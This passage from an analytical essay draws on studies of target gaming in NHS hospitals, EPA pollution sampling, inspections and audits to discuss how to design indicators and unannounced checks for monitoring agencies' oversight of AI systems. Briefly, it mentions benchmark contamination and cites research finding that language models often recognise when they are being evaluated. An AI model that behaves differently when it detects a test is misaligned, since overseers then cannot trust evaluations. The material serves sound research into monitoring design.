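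Bevan and Hood also collected evidence that some of these figures were wrong or were achieved in ways that left some patients worse off. Hospitals reported seeing 96 per cent of A&E patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey recalled being seen that quickly. Auditors made spot checks at 41 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 of its patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

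The misreporting was tampering, and the ambulance queues were gaming. The eye clinic took effort away from work that nobody counted, as the multitask model predicts. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations manipulated their figures or their conduct in some way. They stress that nobody audited the data systematically and that most of the evidence was found by chance, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common gaming was.

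Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined the four-hour target at all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. Waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of the gaming or neglect of unmeasured work that critics had predicted.

In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared the change in waits for planned admissions in England with the change in Scotland over the same years, so that trends common to both countries would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment. The shortest waits grew by about a day, but the researchers found no effect on emergency admissions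 or length of stay. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland.

The same researchers did find manipulation when they compared English hospitals. For each additional percentage point of a hospital's waiting list that was about to breach the target, the hospital suspended about 2 per cent more patients from the list, removed nearly 3 per cent more and admitted just under 1 per cent more. Propper and colleagues conclude that the suspensions and removals were probably not gaming in any harmful sense, because they could detect no damage to patients' health. But their health measures covered only people whom hospitals treated, and they acknowledge that some of those removed may never have received hospital treatment.

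Part of the disagreement comes from what each study could detect. Bevan and Hood gathered individual cases, which prove that harm occurred but not how much. Propper and colleagues measured national averages, in which 25 patients who lost their sight would not show up, especially when the outcome measured is death. Both accounts can be true, and on balance the evidence suggests that English waits did get shorter, that some hospitals cheated, and that the cheating was too limited to cancel the gain.

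Later work found that the four-hour target distorted the care of some patients and also benefited them. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) analysed A&E visits from 2011 to 2013. By then a hospital that missed the target paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating one. Departures spiked sharply at four hours, and doctors admitted some patients to wards apparently just to meet the deadline. Yet the target shortened affected patients' waits by an estimated 19 minutes and cut their mortality over the next 30 days by 14 per cent. The estimate assumes that hospitals did not decide which patients to hurry based on how ill they were, and the patients' recorded characteristics are consistent with that.

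The results for other outcomes are more mixed. According to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, which summarises a study of 161 English trusts, shorter waits were associated with larger patient-reported health gains, but also with more readmissions, perhaps because hospitals discharged some people too early.

### When targets help

Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons why the waiting-time targets worked. Most people, including NHS staff, already thought the waits were too long, so the targets may have given staff a shared mission. The government announced the targets years ahead and tightened them each year, which made it worthwhile to reorganise services instead of finding a quick fix. It also provided more money.

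The measure was also close to the goal, since patients want shorter waits for their own sake. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Goodhart's law applies to indirect measures and not to counts of the outcome itself, such as smallpox cases in a vaccination campaign. It points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, an early model for inflation targeting, so he is unlikely to have opposed all targets. One reader objected that a health service can only count the cases it detects and could lower the number by testing less. The A&E figures support this objection, because hospitals and patients disagreed even about how long waits were.

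Warning indicators lack most of these advantages. An override rate measures a society's ability to correct itself only indirectly. Officials whose AI system saves money may not agree that its growing influence is a problem, and nothing comparable to a death rate can confirm that a better reading benefited anyone. So the hospital studies give more reason to expect gaming of these indicators than to expect the improvement that accompanied gaming in England.

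### The dilemma of stakes

Ambulance response times show what can happen to an indicator when the stakes rise. Services had had a target since 1996 to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only about 40 per cent. The target then became a key part of the star ratings for 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. But an official review found that a third of services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes.

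A monitoring regime faces the same dilemma. If a falling indicator has no consequences, ministers can acknowledge it every year and carry on. But if serious consequences follow, the people responsible will look for ways to stop it falling, and the public may get false reassurance. Gaming the indicator also destroys an honest record that someone could have used later, even if people ignored it at the time.

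Penalties can also punish organisations for being candid. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to runs of poor results in its own heart and lung transplants and chose to suspend the programme. Bevan and Hood fear that such organisations will learn that honesty hurts them once others gain by hiding failures. This would be especially damaging for an indicator of corrective capacity, because an office that reports its own mistakes is showing the quality that the monitoring body wants to find.

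### Fixed thresholds and bunching

Automatic penalties require a cut-off. Manheim recommends setting a standard to reduce the pressure to maximise a number, but a standard also concentrates that pressure at the cut-off. Suppose a law requires agencies to correct known errors within 30 days and fines them for each late case. The fine gives an agency no reason to correct an error in two days rather than 29. It also gives the agency no reason to hurry once a case is late, so a late case may wait until day 300, and compliance can rise while the average wait gets longer.

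The English 18-week target for planned treatment seems to have had effects like these. In BMJ Group's *Activity focused on meeting minimum requirement, after which it tails off*, researchers suggest that hospitals close to the required level acted to meet it, while those further away did not bother. The bunching around the target disappeared in 2020–21, when the pandemic made the target unreachable for almost every hospital. The study did not examine motives, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

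Setting each office's threshold from its own past results would keep some pressure on good performers, but it would also penalise them for improving. Soviet planners set targets this way, and the economist Alec Nove observed that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The English waiting-time policy largely avoided both problems. Its maximum wait fell on a published schedule, from 18 months in 2001 to six at the end of 2005, regardless of hospitals' results. A patient left waiting just under one year's limit would soon exceed the next year's, and Propper and colleagues found no build-up of patients at the limit. A fixed schedule suits waiting times because shorter is almost always better, but it would work poorly for override rates because nobody knows the right rate.

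A publicly known threshold also works least well against the person with the most to hide. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on death rates would have identified him in 1988 if applied to his past records. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the cut-off, he would probably have kept his patients' death rate below it, while the check would have cast suspicion on innocent doctors.

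Bunching can help a monitoring body detect manipulation. In the altered ambulance records, the number of responses jumped just below eight minutes and then dropped sharply, whereas unaltered records showed an uneven decline. A single compliance percentage would not have shown this pattern. Monitoring bodies should therefore collect the full distribution of times or scores, even if the law refers only to a cut-off.

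### Readings that open an inquiry

One reply to the dilemma is to have a reading open an inquiry and to base any consequences on what the inquiry finds. Bevan and Hood quote an earlier description of most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning they prompt questions but cannot answer them. The blog post on Goodhart's law likewise recommends using several overlapping measures, retiring them regularly, and using them to trigger close investigation rather than high-stakes action.

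An inquiry suits indicators that are often wrong. Suppose ten of 200 agencies have lost the ability to correct their AI systems, and an indicator flags eight of them along with 19 of the 190 healthy ones. Fewer than a third of the 27 flagged agencies have a problem, so an automatic response would mostly penalise healthy agencies. An inquiry could clear those 19 after looking at their files. At the welfare agency whose override rate fell to 1 per cent, investigators could re-examine a sample of cases to find out why.

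Investigators can also notice things that no indicator covers. Nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia seldom leave without a useful tip from a member of staff. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, staff were distressed by what was happening. Bevan and Hood think a visit might have revealed the problem where statistics alone did not.

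Managers will still go to some trouble to avoid an inquiry. If avoiding one is worth 2 to an office and the burden of faking a point is 3, faking is not worthwhile. If the inquiry brings months of disruption and bad headlines, avoiding it may be worth 5, and the office will fake the point. The first stage should therefore be short and easy for an office with nothing to hide. Visiting some offices with good readings would also help, because a visit would then not imply an accusation.

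The opposite danger is that the inquiry never happens or changes nothing. Bevan and Hood suspect that the British government avoided looking for gaming because it benefited from the improved figures. A ministry that can choose whether to investigate might likewise avoid examining its AI systems. The rules could instead require the monitoring body to begin an inquiry within a fixed period and publish its findings, and the government to respond to them. The inquiry would then be automatic, but any penalty would still depend on evidence and argument.

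When findings can lead to penalties, officials have a reason to mislead the investigators. This is usually harder than adjusting a number, because investigators can ask for other files, question junior staff separately and come back. But inquiries are slow, and an AI system may be doing serious harm in the meantime. In that case the law could halt the system's expansion until the inquiry ends, though this would give the agency a stronger reason to keep the indicator looking good.

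Triggers also fail if the indicator never moves. The override rate stayed at 5 per cent while reviewers missed more and more errors, so it would not have triggered an inquiry. A monitoring body can reduce this risk by investigating when two measures of the same thing diverge, as the hospital records and the patient survey did in A&E. It also needs to open some inquiries when every reading looks normal.

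## Rotating and randomising the indicators

Managers in English hospitals knew which waiting times would count towards their star ratings, because the government published the list. In 2004 Bevan and Hood recommended making the assessment more random, even if that made it somewhat less transparent. They compared it to an exam with unseen questions, for which the safest preparation is to study the whole syllabus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the argument back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that civil service candidates would study harder if they could not tell which part of a subject the test would cover.

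A monitoring body could follow this advice by rotating its indicators, so that different ones count in different periods, or by keeping their weights uncertain. Both methods differ from using many indicators at once.

Adding indicators mainly helps by covering what the existing ones leave out. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art count for nothing. Manheim suggests that even a crude measure of the time pupils spend on art would make schools less inclined to cut that time. But a long list does not prevent gaming when everyone knows the weights. The magazine *U.S. News* ranks American law schools on several indicators with published weights. According to Ederer and colleagues, schools have cut full-time places to raise their median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

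Rotating the indicators and keeping their weights uncertain both make it harder to know which way of gaming the indicators will work. Rotation changes which indicators are on the list. With uncertain weights, the full list may be public, but nobody knows how much each indicator will count until the period is over. Drawing five indicators by lot from a published list of 20 combines the two methods.

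### An agency that knows which task is easier

Ederer and colleagues analyse uncertain weights by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which an employee divides effort between tasks. In their version, the employer can measure both tasks, but only the employee knows which one is easier. For example, a regulator might want a welfare agency to check its AI system's decisions and also keep its staff able to decide cases without the system. The regulator cannot tell which task the agency finds easier.

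If the agency puts effort x into the easier task and y into the harder one, its cost is ½(x + λy)², where a unit of effort on the harder task costs λ times as much as on the easier one. The regulator's benefit is (δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1), so a high δ means she cares mostly about whichever task the agency does less of. She sees an imperfect measure of each task and rewards the agency at a fixed rate per point on each measure.

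If she publishes equal rates, the agency puts all its effort into the easier task, even if the other is only slightly harder. She could correct this by paying λ times as much for the harder task, but she does not know which one that is. Letting the agency choose between two reward schemes does not help either. A scheme that pays extra for checking decisions is meant for agencies that find checking hard, but an agency that finds checking easy will like it even more and will put all its effort into checking. Ederer and colleagues prove that no choice of published schemes of this kind can get both types of agency to work on both tasks.

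The alternative is to toss a coin and reveal the result only after the agency has done the work. One task then earns the full rate β, and the other earns kβ, where k lies between −1 and 1. An agency that has put everything into one task will earn either a lot or very little, so a cautious agency insures itself by doing some of both. The remaining difference in effort is

x − y = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

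where ln is the natural logarithm and r measures how strongly the agency dislikes risk. The formula applies when the agency does some of each task, which is possible only if k is below 1/λ.

Suppose the harder task costs 20 per cent more, the full rate is 1 and the task that loses the toss earns nothing.

| Agency's dislike of risk (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
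| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

A very cautious agency divides its effort almost equally, while one that does not mind risk ignores the harder task, just as it would if the published rates were equal.

Risk is also the main cost of the scheme, because cautious people want higher pay in exchange for bearing it. A published scheme therefore does better if any one of these conditions holds:

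- the regulator knows which task is harder and can simply pay more for it
- the two tasks are exactly equally hard, so equal published rates already leave the agency willing to do both
- the agency minds risk too little to do both tasks
- the regulator's desire for balance is no stronger than the agency's preference for the easier task (δ is no greater than λ), so it is efficient for the agency to specialise

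Random weights work better if the regulator values balance highly enough and the tasks differ only slightly in difficulty. They also work better if the agency strongly dislikes risk and the measures are accurate, or if errors in the two measures are small or tend to move together. Accuracy matters because rewarding mainly one measure at a time gives up the chance for errors in the two to cancel out. Ederer and colleagues prove these results for extreme values, and their calculations suggest they also hold for more moderate ones.

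Some of these conditions probably hold for the oversight of AI. Balance matters, because a society that notices errors but cannot act on them corrects nothing, and agencies know more than their monitors about which tasks are easy. But measures such as override rates are far from accurate, and attitudes to risk will vary. An official who could lose her job over one bad rating is likely to be cautious, but a company that supplies AI systems to forty agencies can ignore the coin toss if each agency has a separate one, because its good and bad luck will average out. A single toss for the whole country would avoid that.

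The model covers only rewards that rise in proportion to each measure. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published formula could work better than the coin toss, though it would be hard to understand. In the model, the agency may also neglect work but never fakes it. If faking both measures takes less effort than doing both tasks, uncertain weights may lead a cautious agency to fake both.

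### When to announce what will count

Uncertainty can also spread incentives too thinly. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares high-stakes exams with the policing of speeding drivers, and finds that the best rule depends on how hard it is to learn and how much monitoring costs. People who find it hard to act need concentrated incentives, which for pupils who struggle to learn means announcing exactly what the test will require.

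The reasoning matters to any monitoring body that cannot examine everything. Suppose an agency has 20 duties and the monitors can examine five each year. The agency incurs a penalty for each neglected duty that the monitors examine.

| Cost of doing each duty | Penalty | Duties done if the five are secret | Duties done if the monitors announce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
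| 5 | 16 | 0 | 5 |

When the five are secret, each of the agency's 20 duties has a one-in-four chance of being examined. With a penalty of 8, the expected penalty for neglecting a duty is 2, which is less than the cost of 3 to perform it, so the agency neglects all 20. Announcing the five would at least get those done. With a penalty of 16, the expected penalty is 4, so the agency performs all 20 duties if the five are secret, but only those five if they are announced. If each duty cost 5 to perform, the agency would neglect them all under secrecy even with a penalty of 16.

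An agency that has lost most of its experts resembles the one in the last row. Monitors might do better to tell it exactly which five things to fix, while letting a more capable agency guess. The capable agency would probably call this unfair, and some agencies might try to appear weaker than they are.

### Drawing five indicators out of twenty

Rotation deters gaming when it reduces the expected gain below the resources gaming requires. Suppose gaming one indicator uses 3 units of an office's resources and brings it 10 if the indicator counts that year. If the indicator always counts, the office comes out 7 ahead. If the monitoring body instead draws five of 20 indicators by lot each year, the expected gain is a quarter of 10, or 2.5, which is less than the 3 units used, so gaming leaves the office worse off on average.

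The draw of the five indicators has to come after the year's work. If the body announces them in January, the office will game those five and come out 35 ahead. A fixed timetable, in which each indicator counts every fourth year, has the same weakness because the office knows when to prepare.

Rotation also fails to deter gaming if one act has a lasting effect. Padding the override rate with trivial changes takes fresh effort every year, but an office that relabels its junior posts as expert ones, or rewrites the definition of an error in its software, only has to do so once. If the effect lasts four years, the expected gain is 4 × 2.5 = 10, against a cost of 3. Even if it lasts only two years, the expected gain is 5. To deter gaming that lasts four years without cutting the reward, the body would have to draw only one indicator a year, or keep drawing five and enlarge the pool to at least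 67. Gaming that raises two indicators at once would double the expected gain.

The draw reduces the reward for honest work just as much as the reward for gaming. If repairing the underlying problem costs 10, the repair has to last more than four years before the office gains from it, and a manager who expects to leave sooner has little reason to start. For an office that is indifferent to risk, the draw is equivalent to counting all 20 indicators every year and paying 2.5 for each. For such an office, rotation deters gaming only by lowering the stakes. Beyond that, rotation makes people who dislike risk somewhat more cautious, and it saves money if the body measures five indicators instead of 20.

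Manheim notes that lotteries can also help a monitoring body evaluate its own indicators. If the body draws lots to decide which offices are rated on review time and which on overrides, it can later compare the two groups to see how each rating changed people's behaviour.

### How a coding benchmark wore out

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen to a measure that stays fixed and public. It is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. An AI model receives the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three checking each one. It became a standard way to compare AI models, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

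OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one case, a correct fix would fail unless it included a function with a particular name. These faults had been there since the benchmark's release and made models look worse than they were.

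The other reason is contamination, meaning that the models' training data included problems or answers. OpenAI used one of its models to prompt three others, including one from Anthropic and one from Google. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem. Contamination raises scores, and it can happen without dishonesty because developers commonly train their models on open-source code.

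The two faults interact. At least 16 per cent of the full set is flawed, so if those problems could not be solved honestly, no model could honestly score much above 84 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Yet one OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the problem did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later release of the software. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory of the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10 per cent, but its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark flawed.

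New problems can remove contamination for a while, but they don't fix faulty tests if they come from the same kind of source. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, as before, and others accepted incomplete fixes. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

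When a monitoring body plants errors for human reviewers to find, the reviewers may learn the old cases, in which case new ones will help. But some of the planted "errors" may also be decisions that a sensible reviewer would defend, and a new batch written by the same people will probably contain more of them.

### Broken trends and anchor indicators

AI developers mostly want to know which model is better now, but a monitoring body has to detect a slow decline, which requires readings that stay comparable for years. Suppose an indicator of corrective capacity falls by one point a year, while chance typically moves each reading by four points. After twelve yearly readings, the estimated decline would be about three times its typical error, which is strong evidence. If rotation leaves only three readings, in years two, six and ten, the estimate would be 1.4 times its typical error, and an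 analyst could easily put the decline down to chance.

Changing the indicators also makes an overall score hard to compare from year to year. If this year's five indicators average 72 and next year's five average 64, the score falls by eight points even if none of the 20 indicators has changed. The monitoring body can avoid this by measuring all 20 every year and drawing lots only to decide which ones have consequences. But it then loses the saving from measuring fewer indicators, and the scores still won't be comparable once it replaces one of the 20.

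A cheaper remedy is to keep a few anchor indicators, which the body measures the same way every year. People have the most time to learn how to game an indicator that never changes, so anchors should carry no rewards or penalties. They should also be either hard to fake, such as how well an office works during an unannounced week without its AI system, or of a kind that nobody gains much by faking, such as an anonymous survey of reviewers.

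When the body replaces an indicator, it should first run the old and new ones side by side. If the old one reads 60 and the new one 48 in the same year, an analyst can continue the old series by adding 12 to later readings of the new one, so a reading of 45 the following year becomes 57. This assumes that the two would always differ by the same amount. If gaming had already inflated the old indicator by ten points, the continued series would stay ten points too high and never show the decline that the gaming concealed. Several years of overlap reduce this danger, because the analyst can see whether the gap is growing. If it is, someone should find out why before joining the series.

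Epoch AI faced a break of this kind in February 2026, when it upgraded the software and limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified. Key models scored significantly higher when Epoch retested them under the new setup, and its default graph now leaves out the older results. Retesting works here because an AI model from 2025 can usually still be tested in 2026. A monitoring body can't go back and measure a ministry as it was in 2025, so it has to start the new indicator before it stops the old one.

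### Choosing replacements

Whoever runs the rotation can also use it to drop indicators that are getting worse. Suppose ten of the 20 indicators rise by three points in a year and ten fall by three, so the average does not change. A government that can retire five of the falling ones before publication can report an average rise of one point without publishing a false figure.

Ederer and colleagues also consider an employer who chooses the weights after seeing the results. In their model, this balances effort even better than tossing a coin to choose them. The employer saves money by giving less weight to whatever the employee did most of, so the employee, expecting this, spreads the work more evenly. A government grading its own record has the opposite interest and would give the most weight to whatever went well.

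Manheim recommends that someone not directly involved make such choices by an open procedure, or that the organisation commit in advance to a random method and apply it at the end of the period. For example, a country's auditors could hold the draw in public. The rules could also require the monitoring body to explain, before the next reading comes in, why it is retiring an indicator, and to keep publishing that indicator for some years. A government would then gain little by dropping an indicator.

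The coding benchmarks are a mixed precedent. OpenAI released one, retired it, recommended another and then withdrew the recommendation, while its own models competed on the scores. It published evidence for retiring the first and for no longer recommending the second, so outsiders could question both decisions. But Manheim has an uninvolved party in mind for this role, and OpenAI was competing on the benchmarks it managed.

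The supply of replacements is also limited. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for less than five months. If five indicators are drawn at random each year from a pool of 20, about 14 will have counted at least once after four years, and about 19 after ten. This matters little if the body has published the whole list and relies on people not knowing which indicators will be drawn. If it relies on keeping the list secret, people will work out the indicators as the rewards appear. Offices that have seen similar indicators will have an advantage even on an unfamiliar one, just as pupils benefit from knowing the usual types of exam question.

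After its second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models, rather than benchmarks built from old bug reports. Indicators of corrective capacity would be harder to replace than programming problems. A monitoring body would need several years of readings to learn what is normal for a new indicator, and few of the proposed candidates are hard to fake. If it has only six sound indicators, it would probably do better to keep using all six, with low stakes attached, than to rotate them with weaker ones.

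## Hidden audits and unannounced checks

A hidden audit is a check whose timing, place or content is unknown beforehand to the people it covers. A monitoring body with only a few sound indicators can keep using all of them and make its checks unpredictable, rather than rotate the indicators so that offices don't know which will count. A welfare agency may know that its override rate counts but not which of last month's 1,000 cases an auditor will reopen, so it can't be sure whether a false reading will be caught.

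### How often to check

Suppose an office gains b from a false report that nobody detects and loses F if an auditor catches it. If auditors check a share p of all reports and always recognise a false one, the office can expect to gain

(1 − p) × b − p × F

from each false report. The expected gain reaches zero when p = b/(b + F), so a higher audit rate makes honesty the better choice. With b = 10 and F = 90, the threshold is 10 per cent. At an audit rate of 5 per cent, a false report would still bring in 5 on average, and at 20 per cent it would lose 10.

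| Penalty (F), when the gain is 10 | Audit rate needed if checks never miss | Audit rate needed if checks miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 20% | 40% |
| 90 | 10% | 20% |
| 990 | 1% | 2% |

The last row requires auditing only one report in a hundred, which is cheap, but it also requires a ruinous penalty that managers and courts are often unwilling to impose. An auditor may also hesitate to report a fault that would bring such a penalty. The penalty also has to reach the person who decides to cheat. If the agency pays the fine and the official who faked the figures has already moved to a better job, F is close to zero for that official, and hardly any audit rate will deter the next one.

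Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. Successful audits seem pointless, because auditors find nothing when every office reports honestly. A monitoring body short of money will then be tempted to stop auditing, which gives offices a reason to cheat again. Suppose an audit costs the body 1 and catching a false report is worth 20 to it. The body is willing to audit only if at least 5 per cent of reports are false. In equilibrium, exactly 5 per cent are false, and the body audits at the rate that leaves offices indifferent between honest and false reporting. A larger penalty for false reporting therefore reduces the number of audits but not the amount of cheating.

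The body can deter cheating by announcing an audit rate above the threshold and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) studied an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Without the commitment, the inspector uses the same random schedule, but the other side sometimes cheats.

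If the law allows two visits to each office a year and both have happened by June, the office has no inspection to worry about until January. The monitoring body could instead give every office a one-in-six chance of a visit each month, regardless of earlier visits. Offices would still average two visits a year, although about one in nine would receive none. With 200 offices, the total would usually fall between 365 and 435 visits, so the body could still plan its budget.

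### How many cases to check

An auditor may also want to know whether any reports are false. If 5 per cent are false and the auditor picks n reports at random, the chance that all n are true is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 reports this is just under 5 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false report.

| Share of reports that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
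|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks an auditor needs hardly depends on the total number of reports. It is 59 for a million reports and 51 for 200. The quality of each check matters more. An auditor who recognises only half of the false reports needs 119 checks instead of 59. If the check also wrongly condemns 2 per cent of honest reports, an auditor who examines 59 honest ones has about a 70 per cent chance of accusing somebody falsely. A second person should therefore look at each suspicious case before anyone acts on it.

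A sample large enough to find cheating may be far too small to deter it. If an agency files 10,000 reports and auditors check 59, each report has a 0.6 per cent chance of being checked. If a false report brings a gain of 10, the penalty would have to be nearly 1,700 to deter a single one at that rate. With a penalty of 90, the auditors would need to check 1,000 reports. Checking 59 works better against an agency that files many false reports. If 500 of the 10,000 are false, the checks will probably expose at least one, and that discovery needs to lead to a wider search.

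### Good behaviour on the watched days

Unpredictable checks matter most where people can improve their behaviour for just a day. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many of its monitoring sites sample particle pollution only every sixth day, because staff must collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. On the agency's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling. The EPA publishes the calendar of sampling days before each year begins. Counties that exceed a national limit face stricter rules for their factories, and they can lose federal approval for road projects if they keep exceeding it.

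Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure air pollution on the five days between samples. Between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution near 1,193 sites was 1.6 per cent lower on sampling days, about the difference between weekday and weekend air. Little else follows a six-day cycle, and the gap was absent where nobody had a reason to create it, both near sites that sampled every day and near more than 800 sites that tracked toxic pollutants without any legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1 per cent disappeared afterwards.

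The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7 per cent, when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no gap when they had been far below it. Assuming that pollution at ground level changed in the same proportion, a county with 15.5 micrograms on ordinary days would have recorded about 14.5 on sampling days, and so appeared to comply.

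Zou suspects that local governments played a part, because they forecast air quality every day, while factories seldom see even last month's readings. When cities expect bad air, they issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10 per cent more likely to start a warning on a sampling day, which affected about 100 of 6,232 warnings. This is evidence that cities timed warnings strategically, but Zou did not observe any official coordinating with a factory. The satellite passes over once each morning and measures the whole column of air above a ten-kilometre square, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

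Where a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the former sampling days and barely changed on other days. So people had been suppressing emissions for a day rather than moving them to the next day. Residents had slightly cleaner air one day in six, but the EPA's records made the other five days look equally clean.

Zou doubts that a random calendar, the obvious remedy, would stay secret, because the EPA would probably have to draw it up in advance to organise the field work, and local officials might pass it on. More frequent sampling may be more reliable. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still detected gaming at those far from any daily monitor.

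Frequent sampling does not help if the people who run a monitor can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared when monitors shut down with when local governments issued their own warnings of bad air. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that appeared to shut down strategically. A monitoring body should treat missing readings as data and check whether an office's log tends to have gaps in its worst weeks.

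The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months to watch how staff wash their hands, give drugs and keep records. Once the inspectors arrive, however, staff know they are being watched. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used 2008–2012 records from 1,984 hospitals, drawn from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

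Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). Across the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks, that would mean about 290 fewer deaths, with a confidence interval of about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, 99.5 per cent of the results were smaller than the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

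Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left, and that the researchers found no link to the things inspectors look for, such as hospital-acquired infections. The researchers think staff may simply have been more alert. *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like inspection week. Hospitals can hardly do so deliberately until someone finds out which changes saved lives.

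A fall in deaths is much harder to fake than tidy records, so the hospitals probably did perform a little better during inspections than in an ordinary week. This difference matters if a monitoring body wants to measure ordinary performance. If it arrives unannounced and asks an office to work for a week without its AI system, the staff will concentrate and the managers will cancel leave. The results will be a fair guide to what the office can do when it tries, but not to how carefully its reviewers check the system's recommendations when nobody is watching. AI systems can sometimes recognise a test too, as Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025).

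### Checking work that is already finished

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by rechecking completed work, because a measurement can't be taken more carefully after the fact. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, shows how much difference such checks can make as part of a wider reform.

Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The plants choose and pay the auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency gets more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking some of the measurements they reported.

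Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two nearly equal groups. One group kept the existing rules, while the researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of these auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

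The auditors knew about the 20 per cent chance of a recheck, but nobody told them or the plants when or where the engineers would arrive. In the inspection game, that rate deters cheating if the penalty is at least four times the gain. The researchers announced no penalty in the first year, though auditors may have feared losing future work.

The audits were of little use under the old rules. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for boiler dust, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. Under the new rules, that share fell to about 5 per cent.

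Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant where the new rules applied. Having better auditors therefore cannot explain the difference between the groups.

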